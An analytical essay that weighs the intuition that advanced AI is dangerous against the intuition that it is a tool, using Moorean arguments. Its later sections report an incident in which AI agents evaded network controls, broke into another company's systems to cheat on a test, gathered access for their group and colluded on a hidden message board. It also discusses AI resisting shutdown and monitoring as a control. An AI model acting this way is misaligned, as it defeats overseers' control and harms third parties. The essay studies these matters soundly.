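# Is advanced AI obviously dangerous, or is it just a tool? How to weigh two rival common-sense intuitions

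## What is a Moorean argument, and how can both sides of the AI debate use one?

Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Much of the dispute is about technical questions, such as how fast AI systems will improve, what goals they will end up with, and whether people will be able to switch them off. But some people on both sides think the answer is obvious before considering those questions. Some find it obvious that creating beings smarter than humans is dangerous (the danger intuition). Others find it obvious that AI is software that people use, and so cannot wipe out humanity (the tool intuition). An intuition here means a judgment that seems true on consideration and is not inferred from an argument.

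The opinions that go with them differ widely. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI, if it arrives this decade, will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an April 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

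A person with a firm intuition can also use it to reject an argument without finding the mistake in it. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, starts with an argument of Zeno's: anything that moves performs infinitely many tasks, since it crosses infinitely many stretches of space; nothing can perform infinitely many tasks; therefore nothing moves. Sampson admits to not knowing where this goes wrong, but still believes that things move, because it is far more believable that one of the two abstract premises is false than that cars and birds stand still. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, after the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958). Someone who makes the shift rejects a premise of a valid argument because the denial of the argument's conclusion is more believable than that premise.

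### Moore's two hands

The best-known example is Moore's lecture *Proof of an External World* (Moore, 1939). Immanuel Kant had called it a scandal that nobody could prove the existence of things outside us. Moore responded by holding up one hand and saying "Here is one hand", then holding up the other and adding "and here is another". Hands are external things, so external things exist. Moore called this proof "perfectly rigorous" and compared it to the way people settle ordinary doubts. If someone doubts that a page contains three misprints, a friend can prove it by pointing to each one.

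Moore expected his audience to be dissatisfied. He thought they wanted a proof that his hands were really there, which would have required him to prove that he was not dreaming. He conceded that he could not do this but denied that it mattered, since a person can know things without being able to prove them.

Moore's lecture argued that material things exist, although readers have usually taken it as an attempt to refute scepticism, the view that nobody knows whether there is an external world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore*, he later explained that holding up a hand disproves "there are no material things", but that he had never thought anyone could refute "nobody knows for certain that there are any" so simply. He answered the sceptics differently in several other papers. One of Bertrand Russell's sceptical arguments relied on four assumptions,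 and Moore replied that he was more certain of knowing that the thing in front of him was a pencil than he was of any one of the four, let alone all of them. That comparison, rather than the gesture with his hands, is what matters for arguments about AI.

### Breakfast before lunch

The philosopher William Lycan gives the clearest statement of the comparison in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*. His example comes from Moore's dispute with the idealists, who held that reality is fundamentally mental. One of them, J. M. E. McTaggart, argued that time is unreal.

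Moore responded to such a claim by drawing a consequence from it about his own day. If time is unreal, nothing happens before anything else, so Moore did not have his breakfast before his lunch. Lycan then supposes, generously, that the idealist's argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Even so, anyone can consistently reject the conclusion by also rejecting a premise. A deductive proof is therefore, in Lycan's phrase, no more than "an invitation to compare plausibility". The idealist would like to keep the premises and give up the belief that Moore had breakfast before lunch, but anyone else is free to keep that belief and give up a premise.

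Lycan argues that Moore has excellent grounds for believing "I had breakfast before lunch": he always eats in that order, and he remembers doing so today. The idealist's case against it relies on the kind of premise McTaggart used, that pastness and futurity are monadic properties of events. (A monadic property is one that a thing has by itself, as a ball is round, and not in relation to something else, as a ball is left of a chair.) It is hard to see how anyone could be surer of that premise than of the order of their meals, so at least one of the idealist's premises is false. Lycan allows that finding out which would be instructive, but Moore can defend common sense without doing so, and without even knowing exactly what the premises are.

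### The general form

With P1 to Pn for the premises and C for the conclusion, the reasoning runs:

1. P1, P2, … Pn together entail C.
2. Not-C is more believable than P1, P2, … Pn taken together.
3. So at least one of P1, P2, … Pn is false.

Line 2 can be read in two ways. Lycan asks which single claim in the inconsistent set is the least plausible. Sampson compares the common-sense claim with the claim that all the premises are true. The two tests give the same result for breakfast and lunch, but they can give different results in other cases. Suppose someone is 85% sure of each of five premises, considers them independent, and is 55% sure that the conclusion is false. Each premise is more believable than the denial of the conclusion, but the chance that all five are true is 0.85^5, or about 44%, which is lower than 55%. Sampson's test seems better because the argument establishes its conclusion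 only if every premise is true.

If the premises entail C, they cannot jointly be more probable than C. Someone who is 90% sure of not-C can therefore give the premises together a probability of at most 10%. But the shift does not make that person any surer of not-C. This limit didn't matter for Moore, who was as sure that he had eaten breakfast as he was of practically anything, but it matters more for someone who starts out only moderately confident.

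### Two mirror-image arguments about AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, boil the case for doom down to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

The argument is valid. A person with the tool intuition can turn it round:

1. AI is software that people use, and software cannot wipe out humanity.
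2. So AI systems will not destroy humanity.
3. So some premise of the case for doom is false.

The same shift works on longer versions of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues give five steps: people find it hard to specify what they want an AI to do; almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources; a system that can improve itself could quickly pass human intelligence; it would resist attempts to correct it; and by then humans could not regain control. Someone sure enough that software cannot wipe out humanity will conclude that there is a mistake somewhere in the five steps, without having to identify it.

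Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would still want the optimist to say how humanity will survive and to defend that answer. They list four ways it might: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. A Moorean claims to be exempt from this demand. The exemption is a little awkward here, because a ban or good detection would save humanity only from software that could otherwise have destroyed it, and the tool intuition is that no software could.

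For the opposite shift one needs a case for reassurance. Mitchell's interview contains the makings of one, since she also doubted that a superintelligent system (one that surpasses humans at nearly every cognitive task) would fail to care about human values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. Spelled out, with a second premise that she left unstated, the thought becomes:

1. A superintelligent system would care about human values.
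2. A system that cared about human values would be no danger to humanity.
3. Therefore, creating a superintelligent system is not dangerous.

A person with the danger intuition replies:

1. Creating beings smarter than humans is obviously dangerous.
2. So creating a superintelligent system is dangerous.
3. So some premise of the case for reassurance is false.

Other arguments for reassurance don't directly contradict the intuition that AI is dangerous, so a Moorean reply to them needs an extra step. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, breaks down the investor Marc Andreessen's reasoning into premises. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Another is that stories of doom contradict themselves, because their machines can destroy the world yet are so limited that a bug in their code could derail them. He concludes that arguments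 for existential risk are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern. That conclusion is only about the arguments, and creating smarter beings could be dangerous even if everyone who has argued so has argued badly. To use the danger intuition here, one must first draw out a consequence that it does contradict, for instance that nobody has good reason to worry. Moore similarly had to draw out a consequence of the unreality of time that contradicted what he knew about his breakfast.

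The two shifts have the same form, but concluding that AI is safe requires more confidence than concluding that it is dangerous. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will not destroy humanity may reasonably reject the argument that it will, but that still leaves a 10% chance of destruction, which few people would call safe.

### Does the shift beg the question?

An opponent will complain that each of these replies assumes what it is meant to show. The two sides are disputing whether software can wipe out humanity, so starting from the claim that it cannot looks like cheating. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Barry Stroud made the same complaint about Moore.

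Lycan answers that Moore compares two claims and asks which deserves more belief, without assuming in advance which should win. Sampson adds that arguments have to stop somewhere. A proof that nothing moves ultimately rests on premises supported only by their seeming true. The Moorean's premise has the same kind of support, and the proof's premises are no more credible for having been stated first.

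Stroud used a story to explain why Moore's argument did not satisfy him. A duke has been murdered in a country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone present from the duke's secretary, eliminates the names one by one, and announces that he knows the butler did it. The master detective points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply, "I know it was the butler, so you must be wrong." Stroud thought Moore was in the apprentice's position. Lycan replies that the apprentice made a blunder anyone can recognise, trusting a list supplied by a suspect, and that nobody has found a comparable blunder behind Moore's belief that he has hands.

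This seems right about hands. But the defence is only as strong as the track record of the belief it protects, and neither intuition about AI has a record comparable to that of everyday beliefs about our hands or this morning's breakfast.

Lycan's reply also requires someone to make the comparison. He complains that Stroud never took a particular sceptical premise and asked whether it was really more plausible than "I know I have hands". Moore could skip the details because he was arguing against pure metaphysics, which Lycan thinks is never as credible as a humble fact about one's own day. But Lycan grants that scientific evidence can overturn common sense and has done so. People once found it obvious that the earth was flat and did not move. The case for doom contains some philosophy, but it also contains claims about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, which can't be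 dismissed as metaphysics.

Even the philosophical premises may deserve consideration. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, gives the example of special relativity, on which two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another. The neo-Lorentzian view keeps the common-sense idea that events either happen at the same time or do not, and it makes all the same predictions as relativity, so no experiment could decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and the principle that one should prefer simpler theories is philosophical. If that principle can defeat a common-sense belief, other philosophical premises might too, so one has to weigh each of them before dismissing it. This counts equally against dismissing the case for AI doom as armchair speculation and dismissing the case for reassurance as wishful thinking.

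### A method open to both sides

Philosophers say that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Modus ponens is the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B"; modus tollens is the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Two people can therefore agree on "if A then B" and reach opposite conclusions. In *One Man's Modus Ponens*, the essayist Gwern treats the saying as another name for the Moorean shift and warns that the shift can license fanaticism. His example is the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian holding to the gospels despite evidence from biology to an innocent defendant who remembers not committing the crime and is unmoved by strong evidence of guilt. Anyone with a firm enough belief in almost anything could make the same comparison.

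Lycan himself remarks that people accept deductive arguments mainly when they already believe the conclusions, as Nathan Ballantyne notes in *On Evidence in Philosophy*, a review of Lycan's 2019 book of that name. Ballantyne also turns Lycan's Principle of Humility against him. It holds that a person does not know something if equally intelligent people who have thought about it as much and are no more biased deny it for reasons. Moore's claim about his breakfast meets this standard easily because nobody denies it, but it is less clear that the intuitions about AI do. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, while Mitchell, who also studies these systems, thinks the talk of extinction is a distraction. If Lycan's principle is sound, it is doubtful that either camp can claim to know it is right.

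Gwern notes that when two arguments have contradictory conclusions, at least one of them is flawed, but the contradiction does not show which, so one has to look for evidence outside both. The same is true of two opposing Moorean shifts. Each side treats its confidence in an intuition as a reason to reject the other's premises, and can do so equally well whether or not that confidence is justified. Sampson says that the force of a Moorean argument depends on how much confidence a claim deserves, not on how much people have. Both camps in the AI dispute are very confident, but they cannot use the method to find out whether their confidence is justified.

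## Why does it seem obvious that creating smarter beings is dangerous?

On 29 March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen".

In his next sentence, he allows that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself. That would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and he thought nobody had them. So the danger he found obvious was that people would die if they built such a thing unprepared.

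Yudkowsky also wrote that, according to friends, when people outside the industry first hear that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) might cause extinction, they reply, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. It is probably the closest his article comes to showing ordinary people's intuition that AI is dangerous, though the report is second-hand and the people had just heard extinction mentioned.

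In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes them calling the disaster "horribly straightforward". They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive but easy to predict the outcome. Quirk reproduces two of their examples of easy predictions in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* You can be nearly certain that your lottery ticket will lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up, and you can know that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can trace its molecules.

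Those predictions are easy because we know what share of the possibilities leads to each outcome. Almost every draw loses, and almost every path the molecules could take ends in a glass of water. The matching claim about AI, which critics dispute, would be that almost every goal a superintelligence might end up with leads to our deaths.

Others share the intuition but claim less than Yudkowsky and Soares. The journalist Kelsey Piper, reviewing their book in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of what they say, yet she calls the plan to build superintelligence "ludicrously dangerous". Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer, as Fortune reported, that the probability of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. Someone can accept Hinton's range, find the project plainly dangerous, and still think Yudkowsky far too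 confident, because calling the project dangerous is a weaker claim than his.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and babies

People who try to explain why the danger seems obvious usually start with other animals. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) writes that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than we are. He presents this as the reasoning behind Alan Turing's prediction, in a 1951 lecture, that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* credits Russell with naming this the "gorilla problem".

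Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, but that doesn't make chimpanzees any safer from us. This reply seems right, because humans decide whether chimpanzees survive even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

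The comparison supports the claim that a large enough advantage in planning and technology can let one group determine whether another survives. It does not explain why the stronger group would do any harm. Yudkowsky and Soares use orangutans to explain this, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people would like orangutans to thrive, but people destroy the forest because they want the land. The example relies on our already knowing that humans want land, and whether an AI would want anything is a separate question.

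It is also uncertain whether individual intelligence is what made humans dominant. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes very little of his power to his own brain and the rest to knowledge that millions of people accumulated and shared. So an AI somewhat cleverer than any individual would not automatically be a match for humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating with each other, in which case they could acquire Bob's advantages as well as Alice's.

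Hinton instead looks for cases in which the less intelligent party is in charge. He finds one, a baby and its mother, which he calls "the only model we have" (reported in Fortune, 2025). He concludes that developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

Hinton's "only" is too strong if it covers every difference in intelligence. As Grace points out, elephants do not rule gnats, and much smarter people regularly fail to take control of less smart ones. Hinton may have a far wider gap in mind. Even so, in his example the baby gets its way because of what the mother wants, so capability alone doesn't settle the outcome.

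### A parent and a five-year-old

Piper prefers to argue from her experience as a parent. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising the parents can text each other. A five-year-old is astonished that an adult can work out what happened from superglue on the floor and on the child's hands, and the glue missing from the garage. Children who plan to trap a parent in a room and eat ice cream will fail because they don't know what it would take to trap an adult. Piper says it has always been pretty obvious to her that if some being had a comparable advantage over her, she had better hope it was friendly.

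She thinks this argument is stronger than the one from species because it shows that a much smaller gap, between two members of the same species, is enough for one to defeat all the other's plans. It also compares one individual with another, so it avoids the questions that come up in a comparison with humanity as a whole about whether there will be one superintelligence or many, and why many would cooperate.

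Parents have other advantages, since they are bigger and hold the money and the keys. The superglue story is a good one because the parent wins by inference alone. But the analogy doesn't show what a smarter being would want, and it is even weaker on this point than the gorilla analogy, since most parents love their children. Piper uses the relationship between parent and child to show that the weaker party cannot win, while Hinton uses the same relationship to show that the weaker party can be safe anyway. Both can be right, in which case the weaker party's safety depends on whether the stronger party is friendly.

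Yudkowsky's own comparisons in TIME leave out more. He likens humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, or the 11th century fighting the 21st. The book adds a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. These illustrate well how lopsided a contest can be, but each starts after the contest has begun. In chess, for example, the rules make the players opponents and set their goals.

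Kraus questions even whether humans would lose a contest with a superintelligence, because by the time one exists there might also be billions of other highly capable AI systems, and some of them might side with us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those systems on our side, and that the systems could collude and leave humans out.

### Why would there be a conflict?

In the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a system pursuing almost any goal competes with us for them. People who build a skyscraper destroy the homes of the ants on the site without hating the ants. "The problem is utter indifference," Soares says. Fortune reported that Hinton similarly expects any smart agent (a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal) to develop the subgoals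 of staying alive and getting more control.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such predictions project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says that AI will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that, even without a built-in instinct, a machine with any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. A machine could also be dangerous without inventing strange goals, because people are bad at stating completely what they want, as in the stories where someone uses a third wish to undo the first two.

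This answers LeCun's point about instincts, but it doesn't show that the machine would go to extremes. Grace has many goals, such as a good romance, and taking over the universe would in principle help with most of them. She doesn't try because it would take an absurd amount of effort. It might be easier for an AI. Whether it would be easy enough to become the best way to pursue an ordinary goal is an empirical question, which we can't settle by reasoning about subgoals.

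All this assumes that the system has goals in the first place. Piper finds three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for openly:

1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.
3. Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

She finds two more that they rely on throughout but barely defend:

4. Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals.
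5. There is no sense in waiting for more warning signs, so any plan worth carrying out is worth carrying out now.

The analogies with animals, children and armies mostly support premise 1, which Piper accepts. She was unsure whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough to survive, and reading the book didn't change that. Premise 5 is about what to do, so someone could reject it and still think the project is dangerous.

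Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about premise 4. People usually imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT", which answers questions brilliantly and has no plans of its own, rather than a murderous machine that we build and then outwit. But she points out that companies already build agents and want AI employees who can act independently, and that even answering a question sometimes requires a system to make a research plan and carry it out.

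That is good evidence that people will build systems with goals of some kind, but weaker evidence that those goals will be of the dangerous kind. Grace describes a range from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Customers want a system that gets things done, but if the far end of the range is as destructive as Yudkowsky believes, they also have a reason to stop well short of it. Nobody can tell from an analogy where developers will stop.

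### Clever people do not usually kill anyone

A natural objection is that people already differ widely in intelligence, and the smarter ones are not dangerous. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and says that Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world.

Soares replies that "intelligence" can mean what separates nerds from jocks or what separates humans from mice. He means the second, the ability that took our ancestors from the savanna to nuclear weapons. This blocks the inference from Mensa to superintelligence, but it also somewhat weakens the intuition. If ordinary differences between people are no guide to AI, then our experience of clever colleagues and neighbours cannot be what makes the danger obvious. The evidence has to come from much larger gaps in intelligence, of which we have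 far fewer examples.

The objection can also be about motive. An article in Skeptic quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that an AI able to want things would face rewards and punishments, including punishments from us, and would have to develop a moral sense to get by. Russell answers this kind of argument by saying that being good at reaching goals does not change which goals one has. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17. Punishment also teaches an AI only if we are strong enough to impose it, and whether we could do that to an AI smarter than us is the question in dispute.

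### Did intelligence cause extinctions?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues challenge the comparison with other species more directly, on biological grounds. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They say that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or the other's niche.

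They find none of these in the case of AI. AI systems get their energy, chips and raw materials from people, and AI cannot hunt us. Its effect on the climate is up to us. A superintelligence would presumably see that it depends on people much as we depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve us.

The Devonian plants show that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent. But the danger intuition requires only that great intelligence makes extinctions easier to cause, and the plants are not evidence against that. If anything, they support Soares's argument, since they killed on an enormous scale without any intent. Competition for resources is also the mechanism he proposes.

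The point about dependence is a better one, but Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were unnecessary if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without people. They expect full automation to take a long time, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene. Soares is less hopeful about such chances. He recalls that ten years earlier, people assured him nobody would ever let an AI onto the internet, and then companies connected their systems as soon as they could. Both sides agree that our safety would be in doubt once AI no longer needed us, but they disagree about how soon that could happen and whether anyone would step in first.

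### Corporations are smarter than you, too

Big companies can do things no individual can, and they pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare. Grace takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe, replaces "AI systems" with "corporations", and finds that nearly all of it still makes sense. Yet few people expect corporations to exterminate us. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, arguing that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

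One answer is that corporations are not superintelligent in the relevant sense. AISafety.info uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom had in mind groups far more capable than any that exist. Another answer accepts the comparison. A commenter on an AI Impacts list of arguments thinks large corporations could threaten humanity if nobody checked them, and cites leaded petrol as an example of the harm they have been willing to do.

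Grace also mentions the answer that corporations consist of people, which looks like the best one. A company needs its staff and customers, and its staff can refuse orders. But she is right that anyone who gives this answer has to add it to the original argument. The danger then comes from beings that can outdo whole organisations of people and don't need people to function, rather than from any being smarter than a human.

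### A judgment or a short argument?

With the gaps filled in, the reasoning behind the intuition looks something like this:

1. The beings we create will be far better than organised groups of humans at planning and acting in the world.
2. They will pursue goals of their own over time.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with human survival, and the beings will not need us.
4. In a conflict, the far better planner usually wins.
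5. So creating them is dangerous.

AI Impacts describes a similar "second species argument", in which AI is in effect a new species that comes to dominate us because its abilities are superior to ours.

People seem to judge only premise 4 directly. Piper drew it from watching her children fail to fool her, not from a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length for a version of premise 3, which would be odd if it were obviously true. People tend to assume premise 2 without noticing, because of the word "beings". Hearing that companies are creating beings smarter than us makes them picture creatures that want things, but hearing about a much better ChatGPT does not.

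The conclusion can hold even if these premises are quite doubtful, because it is only that creating smarter beings is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that premise 1 is true, that the beings have a 50% chance of having their own goals, that the chance of a deadly conflict if they do is 30%, and that they would win such a conflict 80% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12%. That is dangerous by ordinary standards, since few people would board a plane with a 12% chance of crashing. Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die is likely to be true only if all of these probabilities are high.

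The remaining direct judgment is that it is dangerous to be at the mercy of something far more capable than you whose intentions you do not know. This is very hard to deny, but someone who regards AI as a tool can accept that it is true of beings with intentions and say that software does not have intentions.

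## Why does it seem obvious that software cannot wipe out humanity?

Andreessen (2023) gives the best-known version of this reply in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than your toaster will. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control, rather than an animal that evolution prepared to fight for survival.

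In most people's experience, a program does nothing until someone runs it, and when it goes wrong it usually crashes or gives a wrong answer. Michael Huemer, a philosopher who has long defended the use of intuitions as evidence, turned this into an argument in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* (Fake Nous, 2023). In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person in time. The car failed to brake, but it did not pursue her. Killing everyone on Earth would take a long, complicated plan that could counter everything people might do to save themselves, and a program is very unlikely to carry out such a plan by mistake. This is probably the best argument for the tool intuition, because it explains why ordinary software failures don't lead to extinction.

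Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, defended the same intuition in July 2026, when AI was far more capable. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he writes that computers have no goals apart from what people instruct them to do, and that even a superintelligent one would "sit there waiting for some input from us". He also says the argument for doom becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity", since AI could help to develop vaccines or deflect asteroids. But those are not the only possible outcomes, and even if AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, the risk that it destroys humanity need not be small.

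### Four meanings of "tool"

Someone who calls AI a tool may mean any of four things:

1. AI is not conscious.
2. AI has no goals of its own.
3. People control AI.
4. AI lacks the physical means to kill everyone.

A lack of consciousness and goals is not enough to show that AI cannot wipe out humanity. Viruses have neither, and they have killed millions of people. A lack of physical means would be enough by itself, if it lasted. Human control would also be enough, if it never failed badly and nobody used it to kill everyone. Whether AI has goals still matters indirectly, because a system that pursues nothing will not work against the people controlling it.

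### Does it matter whether AI is conscious?

Huemer updates John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In his version, you sit in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers. A sheet of numbers comes in through a slot, you multiply and add for about a million years, and you pass another sheet back out. You don't know that the first sheet encodes somebody's question to a chatbot and the second encodes the reply, and you would understand neither. A chatbot does the same arithmetic faster, so Huemer sees no reason to think that it understands anything either. He says that the usual extinction scenarios depend on AI literally having desires, as people do.

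Even if Huemer is right about the room, that last step doesn't follow. A reader commented under the essay that he may be confusing consciousness with agency. Huemer discusses the chess program AlphaZero, which shows the difference. To beat a grandmaster, it has to find the few sequences of moves that win among an enormous number of possible games, and have a reply to everything the grandmaster tries. Huemer thought a system could not do this kind of planning without desires, but AlphaZero does it by arithmetic, presumably without feeling anything. If an AI could plan equally well outside chess, a lack of consciousness would not make it any safer.

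### Does AI have goals of its own?

"No goals of its own" can mean that AI pursues nothing at all, or that it pursues only the goals people give it. Andreessen claims the first. This was already doubtful in 2023, and it is false of the AI agents of late 2026, at least if having a goal means adjusting one's actions over time to bring something about.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* explains how such goals arise. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which mostly teaches it to imitate people. To make it useful as an agent, they then reward it for succeeding at tasks such as coding and hacking. This teaches the model to pursue success, including by methods its developers did not intend.

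In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They did this mainly to cheat by finding answers to the test. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

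Kaplan wrote his essay the day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. He points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the system to attempt advanced attacks. Once out, he says, the system finished its assigned task and "dutifully reported its results" without setting itself new goals. If someone tells an AI to wipe out humanity and gives it the power to do so, the fault lies with that person.

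Alexander accepts most of these facts and draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that in a sense the AI was only doing what it was told, "but that's how misalignment was always going to work!" (Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its makers intended.) In the field's most famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible also does what it was told, and turns the whole world into paperclips.

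Alexander has the stronger argument here. Kaplan himself says that an AI that departs from its user's intentions has a bug, which is different from having a goal of its own. That may be true, but a bug in an AI that can plan for days and get through another company's defences is not like the bug that stopped the Uber from braking. Blaming the person who gave the instruction also doesn't make the outcome less likely.

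OpenAI's fuller account, published five weeks later, also counts against Kaplan's description. The company says the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and without human direction. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. Others dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead. A few refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. "Dutifully" doesn't describe much of this. Still, OpenAI could trace the behaviour to training and to the design of the test, so Kaplan may be right that AI does not invent purposes out of nothing. But that isn't very reassuring if the purposes it gets from training can lead it so far from what anyone wanted.

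People have also argued about whether the AI "went rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says in *On the Loose* (2026) that it did, because no human knew of or approved the intrusion, but adds that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. Alexander cites a stricter use of the word, in which a rogue AI has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, these models only misbehaved. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), by Archer and Nobel Suhendra, also rejects the label, though its subtitle says that AIs "still pose risks". Rejecting the label does little to support the tool intuition, since a system can do great damage from its owner's computers.

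### Do people control AI?

The most careful defenders of the tool view, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rest their case on control. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

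*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs, according to the summary in the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The essay's author, oliviahelens, thinks it is deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Both sides treat control as work that somebody has to do. The toaster comparison leaves this out, because nobody has to work at controlling a toaster.

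The July incident gives each side some support. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but no such monitoring was running on these tests. The company says the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT's customers could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So ordinary precautions might have prevented most of the harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But one of the world's leading AI companies did not take them. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the company did not understand their significance until July.

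Kapoor and Narayanan (September 2026) have since responded to this and to similar episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They have kept the phrase "normal technology", but they also call these episodes "loss-of-control incidents". Anyone who uses the second phrase has given up the idea that people control AI simply because it is software.

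### Does AI lack the physical means?

Software has no hands, and AI today depends on people for its electricity and chips. This may be the best reason to think present systems could not wipe out humanity by themselves, but it gives little reason to think no software ever could. Even people who call AI a tool expect this situation to change. Kaplan predicts in Persuasion that AI will soon drive our cars, fly our planes and allocate scarce resources. Andreessen looks forward to AI advisers for military commanders. Kaplan also acknowledges that people could use AI to design deadly and highly contagious viruses, although he thinks the same systems could produce vaccines against them.

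In the long run, the tool intuition therefore depends mainly on the assumption that we can reliably control AI. Huemer gives two arguments that we would keep control even of a superintelligent AI that wanted to kill us.

### The genius in prison

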